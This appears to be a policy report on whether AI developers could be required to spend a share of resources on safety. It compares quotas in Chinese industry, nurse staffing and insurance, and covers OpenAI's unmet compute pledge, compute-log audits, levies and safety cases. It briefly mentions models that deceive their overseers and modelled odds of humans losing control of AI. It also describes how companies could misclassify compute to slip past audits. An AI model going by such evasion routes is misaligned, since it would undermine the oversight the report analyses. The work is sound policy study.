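Earlier state laws show that requiring a spending share achieves little when nobody checks the final accounts. Before the federal rule, 29 states had minimum ratios of some kind. In states that set the minimum for individual policies at 75 per cent or higher, plans below the minimum still covered more than 40 per cent of customers in 2010. One explanation is that state officials used cost forecasts to approve premiums and did not later compare them with what insurers had spent.

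### Safety budgets in mines, factories and building sites

China's mandatory safety budgets are closer to what an AI law might require. They began with coal mines in 2004 and now cover 12 industries, including oil drilling, fireworks and power stations. The finance and emergency management ministries set the current terms in 2022, in *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法* (Measures for the Set-aside and Use of Enterprise Work Safety Expenses). Each firm must put a minimum amount into a fund reserved for safety. The minimum depends on output, project cost or revenue, and tends to be higher for more dangerous work.

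| Type of firm | Minimum contribution |
|---|---|
| Open-pit coal mine | 5 yuan per tonne |
| Underground coal mine prone to gas outbursts or rock bursts | 50 yuan per tonne |
| Housing construction | 3% of construction cost |
| Fireworks maker | 4% of the first 10 million yuan of revenue, falling to 2.5% above 20 million |
| Maker or store of dangerous goods, such as hazardous chemicals | 4.5% of the first 10 million yuan of revenue, falling to 0.2% above 1 billion |

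A chemical company with revenue of 1.2 billion yuan would owe 7.825 million, or about 0.65 per cent. The formula is simple, but *Research on the set-aside, use and administration for work safety expenses* (Ma, Xu and Ma, 2023) gives 3.37 million for the same example because of a misplaced decimal point.

In construction, the rules also protect the safety budget from price competition. A builder must list it separately in its bid and may not reduce it to win the contract. The client must pay at least half of it within a month of the start of work, and main contractors must do the same for their subcontractors. A careful firm therefore no longer loses business to a rival that undercuts it by skimping on scaffolding, which is one of the better arguments for a spending rule in any industry where firms race each other. But the rules create an odd incentive, because the builder must return any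 unspent safety money to the client at the end of the project and so would not keep the saving if it found a cheaper way to keep workers safe.

Firms can spend the money on protective equipment, hazard monitoring, inspections, training, emergency drills, liability insurance, rewards for workers who report dangers, and any other spending "directly related" to safety. They must keep invoices or similar proof. They may not use the fund for employees' pay and benefits or for safety equipment that the law already requires them to build into a new plant.

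Excluding pay prevents the easiest kind of relabelling, in which a firm could charge the fund for a tenth of every manager's salary on the grounds that managers think about safety. But it also encourages firms to spend on things they can buy rather than on staff. Ma and colleagues note that even the wages of full-time safety managers don't count, so a company gets credit for buying a new alarm but not for employing an engineer who knows where to install it. AI safety work is mostly researchers' time, so a law that copied this exclusion would leave out much of what it was meant to fund.

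Firms can also pay into the fund without spending the money. A firm can carry unspent money into the next year, and it stops contributing once the balance reaches three years' worth of contributions. If it spends less than 60 per cent of a year's required contribution, it must send the local safety regulator an explanation that its board or shareholders have reviewed. Under the rules, firms should first use the fund to meet existing legal standards and correct faults that inspectors have ordered them to fix. A firm can therefore satisfy the budget rule by paying for work that other laws already required. That may help a firm that lacked the money to comply, but it adds nothing at a firm that would have complied anyway.

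The ministries clearly expect misuse. The measures ban firms from diverting the money and penalize builders who do so and clients who withhold it. An inspection form for building firms, attached to a copy of the measures posted in 2023, has separate columns for the amounts due, set aside, properly spent and misused. Ma and colleagues describe the problems but don't quantify them. They report that some owners, especially of small and medium-sized firms, see the fund as a cost with no return and contribute less than they should. They also report that safety and finance departments don't talk to each other and that supervisors lack detailed accounting rules. They think the penalties are too weak to deter anyone.

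South Korea has a similar rule for construction. The safety budget for a general building project must be at least 1.86 per cent of labour and material costs, according to the same paper, and the builder must spend more than half of it before the project is 70 per cent complete. Without the deadline, a builder could meet the percentage by buying guard rails in the last month of a project, when they would protect hardly anyone.

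There is little evidence that such budgets prevent accidents. Ma and colleagues credit the Chinese system with strengthening firms' emergency response, but they give no accident figures. Two other studies offer indirect evidence from firms that cut safety spending under financial pressure.

China tightened its environmental law in 2014, which raised costs for polluting industries. In *Dying to Survive*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) counted industrial accidents in news reports from 2008 to 2017 and compared polluting industries with cleaner ones. The two had similar numbers of accidents before 2014. The researchers estimate that the new law then raised accidents in heavily polluting industries by about 60 per cent. Listed companies in polluting industries also cut their safety spending relative to other listed companies. In *The Dark Side of Strengthening Tax Enforcement*, Peng, Huang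 and colleagues found much the same when provinces adopted better tax-collection technology. Firms spent less on safety and gave employees more work, and workplaces became more dangerous.

Both results suggest that safety spending matters, but neither isolates its effect. Pressure to cut costs may also have led firms to rush jobs or put off repairs, as Peng and colleagues' finding on workloads suggests. China's mandatory budgets did not prevent the cuts, although by 2014 they already covered mining, metal smelting, machinery and dangerous goods. Either firms had been spending more than the required minimum and fell back towards it, as India's generous companies did, or they spent less than the minimum and nobody enforced it.

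### Counting nurses instead of money

A government can avoid much of the accounting by setting the quota in people rather than money. Since 2004 California has limited how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse, and the limit on general medical and surgical wards is now five. A hospital can't meet the limit by reclassifying costs, because an inspector can count the nurses and patients on the ward.

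Researchers agree that California's staffing mandate put more nurses on wards, but they disagree about whether it made patients safer. Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2010), in *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States*, surveyed 22,336 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Californian nurses on medical and surgical wards looked after an average of two fewer patients each than those in the other two states. Across the three states, hospitals where nurses had fewer patients had lower death rates. The researchers estimated that with Californian workloads, New Jersey would have had 13.9 per cent fewer deaths among surgical patients and Pennsylvania 10.6 per cent fewer.

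*The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) compared Californian hospitals before and after the state's nurse staffing law. Hospitals that had not met the new limits beforehand increased their number of nurses per patient, but their measured patient safety did not improve relative to hospitals that had already met them.

Cook and colleagues' design is the better test of the law itself. A hospital that chooses to employ plenty of nurses may also have better surgeons and newer equipment, so comparing hospitals at a single moment can overstate the nurses' effect. Cook and colleagues followed the same hospitals over time, which removes most of that problem but could miss a benefit that was small or slow to appear. Both findings may be right, since nurses can save lives in general while the extra ones hired to meet a quota add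 little, particularly if a hospital pays for them by cutting something else.

### When does a minimum raise real effort?

Spending rules worked best on firms that had been doing little or nothing. India's law had its largest effect by getting companies to start giving, even though they could legally decline and the authorities barely enforced the requirement. A single percentage is easy for boards to understand and journalists to check, which may explain why such a weak law led companies to give so much. The rule was useless or counterproductive for firms already above the required percentage. The case for a spending rule is therefore strongest in an industry where many firms spend little. A government that also wants to keep the top spenders from cutting back has to set the minimum near what they already spend, or reward them for exceeding it.

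How much of the new effort is real depends on whether people outside the firm can see what the money bought. Suppliers' invoices, school censuses and headcounts on hospital wards make this possible because they either come from people with no stake in the firm's compliance or are open to an inspector. No such check existed for the costs that Chinese firms relabelled, which were overheads that could pass as research or as office administration. A regulator could audit each frontier developer closely because there are so few, but much of their spending goes on researchers and computing power that can serve safety or products equally well.

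Even real effort helps only if doing more of it produces the intended result. Indian companies knew how to open a school and hire teachers, but American insurers had nothing comparable to buy with the extra money, and their costs rose without any clear gain for patients. Some AI safety work, such as guarding the files that contain a trained model, is like opening a school. For harder problems, such as detecting whether a model is deceiving its overseers, nobody yet knows how much another million dollars would improve safety.

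## Could an AI company's safety spending be defined and checked?

Many of the best-known AI researchers nevertheless want companies to spend far more on safety. In October 2023, a group that included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, called for at least a third of AI research funding to go to safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal reported that the call was addressed to governments as well as companies. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

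Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that safety was getting little attention, citing an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned it. Training larger models with more computing power can make them more capable, but the researchers did not expect this to solve problems such as overseeing a model that gives false but convincing answers. They also expected competition to discourage caution, because a developer that waits for a safety breakthrough may fall behind one that takes the risk.

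These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't explain why the share should be a third. Bengio and colleagues describe that share as comparable to what companies spend on making models more capable, but give no calculation for it. They admit that technical work may not solve the problems in time. They also count a wide range of work as safety spending, including tests for dangerous abilities, work on bias, and defences against AI-enabled attacks. They urged companies and public funders to commit the one-third share, while the laws they asked for dealt with audits, liability and proof of safety.

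### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI had made a promise of this kind in July 2023, three months before the researchers' call, when it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said that 20 per cent "is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

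The words "secured to date" matter because AI companies keep buying chips. Suppose a company had secured 100 units of computing power when it made such a promise, then used 1,000 units over the next four years. It could keep the promise with 20 units, only 2 per cent of what it used.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never come close to getting 20 per cent. They said OpenAI gave the team far less in its quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at around 1 to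 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first, with most of the total in the last year.

Five US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). Their question left out the words "secured to date". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep the promise over multiple years, as NDTV reported. He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not intend to keep its promise, so by answering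 yes the company avoided giving a figure.

OpenAI's original announcement partly supports Kwon's account, since it mentioned that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for "superintelligence alignment" and described work on the safety of existing products, such as preventing misuse and bias, as separate work already under way. Kwon's version is therefore broader than the announcement. Still, the four years run until July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the literal promise.

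### One budget, three safety shares

A law could specify the dates and the total more carefully than OpenAI did, but defining what counts as safety is harder. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research. Of this, $200 million pays for alignment teams, which study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Another $400 million pays for security and for testing models for dangerous abilities. Another $1.5 billion pays for training that makes the models safer and more useful, for example by teaching them to follow instructions and admit when they are unsure.

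| What counts as safety | Safety spending | Share of research | Extra needed to reach one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment teams | $0.2 billion | 2% | $3.13 billion |
| Alignment, security and dangerous-capability tests | $0.6 billion | 6% | $2.73 billion |
| All of these and the dual-purpose training | $2.1 billion | 21% | $1.23 billion |

If the law required 20 per cent, the developer would already comply under the widest definition but would have to spend another $1.8 billion on safety under the narrowest. The Chinese firms disguised office costs as research, but this developer would only have to argue for a convenient definition.

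A company could reasonably argue that work that improves its products also counts as safety spending. OpenAI's announcement lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the current techniques for aligning AI. People rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, which also makes it a better product. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the company's research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as having both public benefit and "for-profit value". Security also serves both purposes, since guarding a model's files protects the public from whoever might steal them and protects the company's most valuable property.

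The regulator could count half of any mixed work, which would put the invented developer at 13.5 per cent, but it would have no reason to choose half. It could also exclude mixed work altogether. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would classify any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. A strict line is sensible for their purpose, which is to verify a slowdown in AI development, because capability research labelled as safety work would defeat the slowdown. A spending rule that used the same line would give companies no credit for making their products more honest or harder to misuse if the same work also made them more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define the boundary precisely.

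The total against which safety spending is measured can be as hard to pin down as the safety spending itself. If the invented developer reclassified $2 billion of its research as product development, its $600 million of safety work would rise from 6 to 7.5 per cent of the research budget without any change in what its staff did. Dean and Larsen give an example of how a company might divide its computing power, with 64 per cent for capability research, 4 per cent for other research, 4 per cent for monitoring misuse, and the rest serving customers or idle. The 4 per cent for other research is nearly 6 per cent of all research computing. If misuse monitoring is counted as safety along with other research, the safety share is 8 per cent of the company's total computing.

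### Counting papers, and one company's own figure

Outsiders have had little evidence of what AI companies spend on safety except the companies' publications. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind, and used a language model to sort them by title into safety, capabilities and other topics. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which has the best reputation for safety of the three.

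Readers soon found problems with Finke's count. Many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog that Finke had not searched. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look smaller. The most serious objection was that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so the count leaves out most of the work that safety research is being compared with. Finke also acknowledged that the method gives a short blog post as much weight as a year-long project.

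The estimate that Bengio and colleagues cited is also poor evidence about company budgets, because it counts publications across the whole field. A company could easily game a law that relied on such counts by splitting one safety paper into four.

Anthropic has since estimated from its own records that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). To reach a third, the company would have to increase that share more than fivefold. The estimate covers one week, excludes salaries and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, but it is much better evidence than a count of blog posts.

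### What could an auditor check?

Company accounts can show roughly how much a developer spends in total. When the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in January 2026, they reported spending $141 million and $216 million respectively on computing power for research, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Z.ai's figure covered only services it bought from others and left out the hardware it owned.

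The accounts did not show how much of this money went on training the models the companies released, so Denain and Wu estimated the share from the models' likely size and the price of renting chips. Their estimates were about 23 per cent for MiniMax and 12 per cent for Z.ai. A training run is a large, distinct event, so if accounts don't show its cost, they are unlikely to show the cost of safety work spread across many teams. A law could make developers keep a separate safety account, as China does for mines and building sites, but the developer would still decide which costs to put in it.

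Payroll records would show how many people belong to a safety team, but not what they work on. Timesheets would help only if researchers filled them in honestly and could say which of their projects were for safety. A headcount also wouldn't show whether staff had the equipment they needed. OpenAI's Superalignment team still had about 25 people when it closed. Its size would have suggested a serious effort even while its members were complaining that they could not get chips.

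Computing logs are harder to fake and contain more detail. Dean and Larsen would have each developer record every job it runs, along with the chips and hours used, the person responsible, and the code and data. AI systems and human reviewers would classify the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe around 30 randomly chosen projects that are not capability research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its size. An outside auditor would then verify the report.

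A company could still cheat by running work on computers outside the log or by misclassifying capability research. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could defeat their basic method, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing power, the method could easily confirm that capability research uses most of it. But the error would be larger than the 4 per cent that goes to other research in their example, so the method could not reliably enforce a small safety quota.

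The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size of a developer's computing resources among the claims that could be verified. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that cloud providers can also tell whether a job is training a model or serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because an auditor who knows the field would have to read the code and question the staff.

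Outsiders have begun to get this kind of access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative from the public version, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they relied on the missing evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. An audit of safety spending could face the same problem, leaving the public with a percentage and little means of judging it. A regulator could at least insist on seeing the full report.

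Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures such as how it divides its computing power, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Amodei wants legislation to provide for embedded evaluators, but his five principles for such a law do not include a minimum share for safety.

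### Why have a quota at all?

A quota protects a careful company from losing ground to its competitors. In Gan's baseline model, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the computing power it receives. A developer that moved a fifth of that computing power to safety would slow its research by about 11 per cent, and a rival that moved nothing would gain on it. If the law required both to move a fifth, neither would gain on the other, though the law would not bind a developer in another country. A quota could also strengthen a company's safety team. Leike's team at OpenAI had only a vague promise to cite when executives turned down its requests for chips.

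A government can also impose a quota without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would ideally limit the risk each company creates, but thinks such a limit would be slow to prepare and open to abuse. An official who wanted to punish a company could pressure the people who assess its risk, whereas a single percentage applies to every company.

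AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains the most detailed quota proposal so far. Companies would have to devote a share of their computing power to safety research, starting at around 5 per cent and rising to perhaps 25 per cent if the early results were good. The group doubts that a regulator could separate safety from capability research, since companies know much more about their own work and most of it will probably combine the two. Auditors would therefore check that the company published the code and results, rather than judge whether the work counted as safety research. A company that used its quota for capability research would be using its own computing power on work that also benefited its competitors.

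But publication also gives companies a reason to keep their best models and methods out of the safety work, because publishing the work would reveal details about them. Researchers might then study an older system whose flaws differ from those of the one the company is about to release. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details, which brings back some of the judgement the rule was supposed to avoid. The project chose the low starting share so that little would be lost if companies spent the whole quota on capability research.

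The 25 per cent is part of a proposal to slow AI development, which would also reserve 70 per cent of computing power for serving customers and leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. A safety quota alone might not slow development, because the company could take the computing power from customers instead of capability research. In Gan's model, taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers doesn't change when the advances arrive.

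Gan finds that fixing a constant share for safety before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety research also makes models more capable. In the model's main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety, especially in the early months, cuts the chance that people permanently lose control of AI from 75 to 51 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, it falls to 14. These figures follow from assumed levels of danger and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger, which a critic of quotas would question.

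In the model, early research is valuable because its results offer protection for longer. That is a reason not to start with a low quota and raise it later, although the AI Futures Project intends the low start as a trial. Too low a minimum could also lead companies that spend more to cut back, as some generous companies in India did when they reduced their giving towards the legal 2 per cent. Anthropic's 6 per cent was a share of research computing alone. If research took three-quarters of the company's total computing, safety would have had 4.5 per cent of the total, just under the proposed starting quota, so Anthropic would have no room to cut.

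The Institute for Progress proposes risk thresholds instead of a standing quota. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. Companies wouldn't have to meet a quota while the danger was low, but the government would have to measure the danger, which a quota doesn't require.

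### Tax credits, levies and disclosure

A tax credit would reward safety research without requiring it. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* sets out a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation for a 25 per cent credit on research in eight areas. These include alignment and security, but also fairness, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, maintain a public safety plan and publish its findings, with some allowance for secrecy.

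The proposal would save a company much less tax than an ordinary 25 per cent credit. In Haykel's example, a company that spends $40 million on qualifying research may exempt $10 million of its income from tax. At the US federal rate of 21 per cent, that would save it $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of what it spent. The credit would save it the full $10 million.

With an ordinary credit, the amount a developer receives would again depend on how safety spending is defined. The invented developer could claim $50 million for its alignment teams alone, or $525 million if it persuaded the tax authorities to accept everything in its widest definition. Because the credit in Haykel's example applies to all qualifying spending, the developer could receive the full $525 million for spending one dollar more than the year before, and nothing for spending one dollar less. A similar threshold tempted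 Chinese firms to relabel costs. A credit for the increase alone would remove this sudden jump, but would not settle what counts as safety spending.

A levy to fund outside research would avoid most of that dispute. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. A levy on research spending would require the regulator to check only the developer's total. At 5 per cent, the invented developer would owe $500 million, two and a half times what it spends on its alignment teams, and could not reduce the bill by calling its product training "safety". It would have a reason to understate its research spending, but auditors could check the figure against chip purchases and cloud bills.

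The public body that distributed the money would still have to decide what good safety research is, but it would have no product of its own to subsidise. It could also use prizes or advance market commitments, which Bengio and colleagues suggest. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy something that meets a stated standard if anyone develops it. Such a commitment works for a tool whose performance a buyer can test, but is much less useful for basic research.

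Outside researchers would have a harder time getting access to the most capable models. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet their quota by donating computing power to safety nonprofits, but computing power is of limited help to researchers who need to study a secret model. A levy also wouldn't pay for guarding the developer's files or monitoring its systems, and the developer might cut its internal safety budget because it was already paying the levy. A government that used a levy would probably need to secure access for outside researchers and keep separate rules for the company's own precautions.

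Disclosure would cost companies the least and could begin soonest. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers first publish their computing shares in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties. They expect executives facing those penalties to check the numbers carefully. Companies would have less to gain from stretching a definition because they wouldn't have to reach a particular share, though they might still do so to impress customers or recruits.

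Disclosure also doesn't require a single definition of safety. The hypothetical developer could report its $200 million, $400 million and $1.5 billion on separate lines, with a description of the work under each, and readers could decide which to count. A company that reported 2 per cent wouldn't have to spend more, but its figures would help legislators see what a quota of 5 or 20 per cent would require before they passed one.

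## Do required safety practices make dangerous industries safer?

A rule that requires specific practices avoids disputes over what counts as safety spending, because inspectors check for a plan, a test or an audit rather than an amount spent. Firms can still game it through paper compliance, producing the documents without changing how they work. Economists have measured how such rules affected American factories and Indian textile mills, and engineers have argued for years about their effect on North Sea oil platforms.

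### Factories that had to plan

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that required manufacturers to plan how to reduce the risks from their toxic chemicals. Each plant had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures. The laws did not prescribe equipment or limit pollution. Massachusetts did not require firms to carry out their plans, so a plant there could comply without changing its operations.

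Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in pollution at plants under a planning law with changes at plants elsewhere. The comparison is needed because pollution might have fallen without the law. Suppose a plant under a planning law cut its releases from 100,000 pounds a year to 70,000, while a similar plant in a state without one went from 100,000 to 85,000. The law's estimated effect would be the difference between the two cuts, or 15,000 pounds a year.

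Bennear found that plants under planning laws reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by replacing a solvent instead of capturing its fumes. So the laws seem to have changed how the plants operated.

Both findings rely on what plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases that firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. A planning law might similarly affect reporting, since a plant that studies its processes may discover leaks it had never counted and report more pollution even if its real pollution fell. Bennear also looked at whether plants under the laws reported fewer chemicals. This matters because a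 plant need not report a chemical it uses only in small amounts, so some pollution could disappear from the register but continue.

The most likely explanation is the one Massachusetts relied on, that many firms would find savings once they looked. This suggests that planning laws will do less where safety measures don't save firms money. A factory that uses less solvent saves money every month, but an oil company that strengthens a platform against explosions may never see a return. Similarly, an AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model usually can't count on recovering the money it spends to fix it.

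The chemical industry tried similar practices without a law requiring them. Its trade association runs a programme called Responsible Care, which requires no particular technology or level of performance, according to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006). To prevent accidents, managers must assess the risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform the surrounding community.

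Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care using data on 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. Companies in the programme polluted more than similar companies outside it, and they reduced their pollution more slowly. King and Lenox weighted each pollutant by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and adjusted for each facility's size and products. King, then at New York University, summarised the results in the Environmental Law Institute's *Beyond Compliance* (2001).

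Companies with poor records may have joined to improve their image. That would explain the higher pollution, but not so easily the slower progress, because a dirtier company should have more cheap reductions left to make. King concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, since a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) warns that voluntary schemes can even increase the remaining risk by giving a false impression that firms have it under control.

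*Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, compares a firm's environmental management system to a word processor, which good novelists use but which doesn't make anyone a good novelist. By the same reasoning, a law that makes firms adopt the procedures of the safest firms may not give them the same results.

### A written argument for every oil platform

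In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a British oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that each operator produce a "safety case" for its installation, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is adequately safe for a particular use in a particular place. The operator identifies what could cause a major accident, explains how it controls those hazards, and argues that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator sets some rules about the contents and challenges the argument. Britain introduced the system in the early 1990s and kept some prescriptive rules alongside it, as Cullen had advised.

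Safety cases have since spread beyond oil. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires its contractors to provide them, and international standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste recommend them, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

Nobody has shown convincingly that required safety practices prevent disasters. Peter Wilkinson helped develop Britain's offshore safety system at the country's safety regulator and later designed Australia's offshore safety authority, so he has good reason to defend the system. Yet in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts that its effect is hard to prove. The British accident figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the system did, so they can't be used to compare accidents before and after its introduction. Injuries that keep people off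 work are common enough to count, but their rate doesn't track the risk of an explosion.

Disasters themselves are too rare to show whether requiring safety cases prevents them. If 200 platforms each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a catastrophe in any year, there would be a 45 per cent chance that none would have one in 20 years. If safety cases halved the risk, that chance would rise to 67 per cent. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the rule had worked.

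The remaining evidence is mostly people's impressions. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Similarly, firms under the American planning laws probably found things because they were required to look. Opinions were mixed on whether safety cases improved companies' safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

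*Lessons from the North Sea*, by University of Maryland law professor Rena Steinzor, is less favorable. It cites a British study that suggested alarming neglect of the physical equipment that keeps platforms safe. The finding doesn't show that safety cases caused the neglect, or that platforms were in better condition before. But it concerns the platforms themselves, and it suggests that a company can maintain its safety case while neglecting its equipment.

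### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, many people urged the United States to adopt safety cases too. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the presidential commission on the spill, disagreed. She set out her objections at length in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised them in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to an engineers' mailing list.

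Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a platform is safe will collect reasons to think so, and will examine different things than an engineer asked to work out how it could explode. Leveson thinks reviewers share the bias of the people who write the safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe, and adds the problem of "after-the-fact assurance".

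The best-known example of paperwork displacing safety work is the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report named the use of safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe, as a major contributor. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, they had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. It describes workplaces where employees spend their time writing elaborate safety cases and little time making the system safe. The documents can then be worse than useless, because people who trust them stop looking for hazards.

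Wilkinson replies that the Nimrod safety case was seriously flawed and a poor guide to how the offshore system works. He accepts the point about confirmation bias, but says this is why regulators in Britain and Australia challenge each safety case so rigorously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, also consider confirmation bias a credible risk, but they reject the claim that firms always write safety cases at the end of a project.

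Rigorous challenge can be the remedy only if someone is able to provide it. Leveson describes meeting a European regulator who said that systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail, so they relied on the companies' calculations of accident probability. When Leveson asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable, the regulator had no answer.

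Regulators need enough inspectors as well as expert ones. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 specialists checking 105 offshore installations, and Britain had about one inspector per rig. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, and would have needed more than 3,300 to match Norway's ratio. Steinzor thought the political climate in Washington made such an increase unlikely. Steinzor also objected to the secrecy of the British system, in which only company officials, regulators and sometimes workers' representatives may read a full safety case. Outsiders therefore can't catch flaws in a safety case that a weak regulator misses.

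A regulator of frontier AI would need far fewer inspectors, but the European regulator's problem would be harder to avoid, because even the developers don't fully understand how their models work.

Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on past accidents, and notes that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases. Wilkinson answers that one navy operates a few submarine designs, while oil companies run many kinds of platform, often unique in their details. Coglianese and Lazer draw the same distinction between industries where firms are alike and those where they differ. Leveson's 2011 paper also said that offshore oil had suffered much higher accident rates under safety cases, but this comparison is weaker because, as Wilkinson points out, the paper gave no source for it.

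The strongest argument for safety cases is that prescriptive rules never require people to explain why the tasks they completed were enough to make a particular system safe. On the same mailing list, Tracy White, who works with safety cases, complained that people used to prescriptive rules think a system is safe because they completed tasks x, y and z. Andrew Rae of the University of York agreed that a properly made safety case should do better than prescription, but doubted that any industry, except possibly railways, consistently made them properly. He compared this to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everybody drives at 50, which at some point can no longer be called a safe car.

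### Who chooses the auditor?

A government short of inspectors can make firms hire outside auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this since 1996, when its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, suggests improvements and reports to the state pollution board. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as firms do in almost every audit market.

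Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, despite rules that looked strict. Each four-person team needed scientific and engineering qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Officials trusted the reports so little that they barely reviewed them.

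For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution board to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to the new system, and the rest hired auditors as usual.

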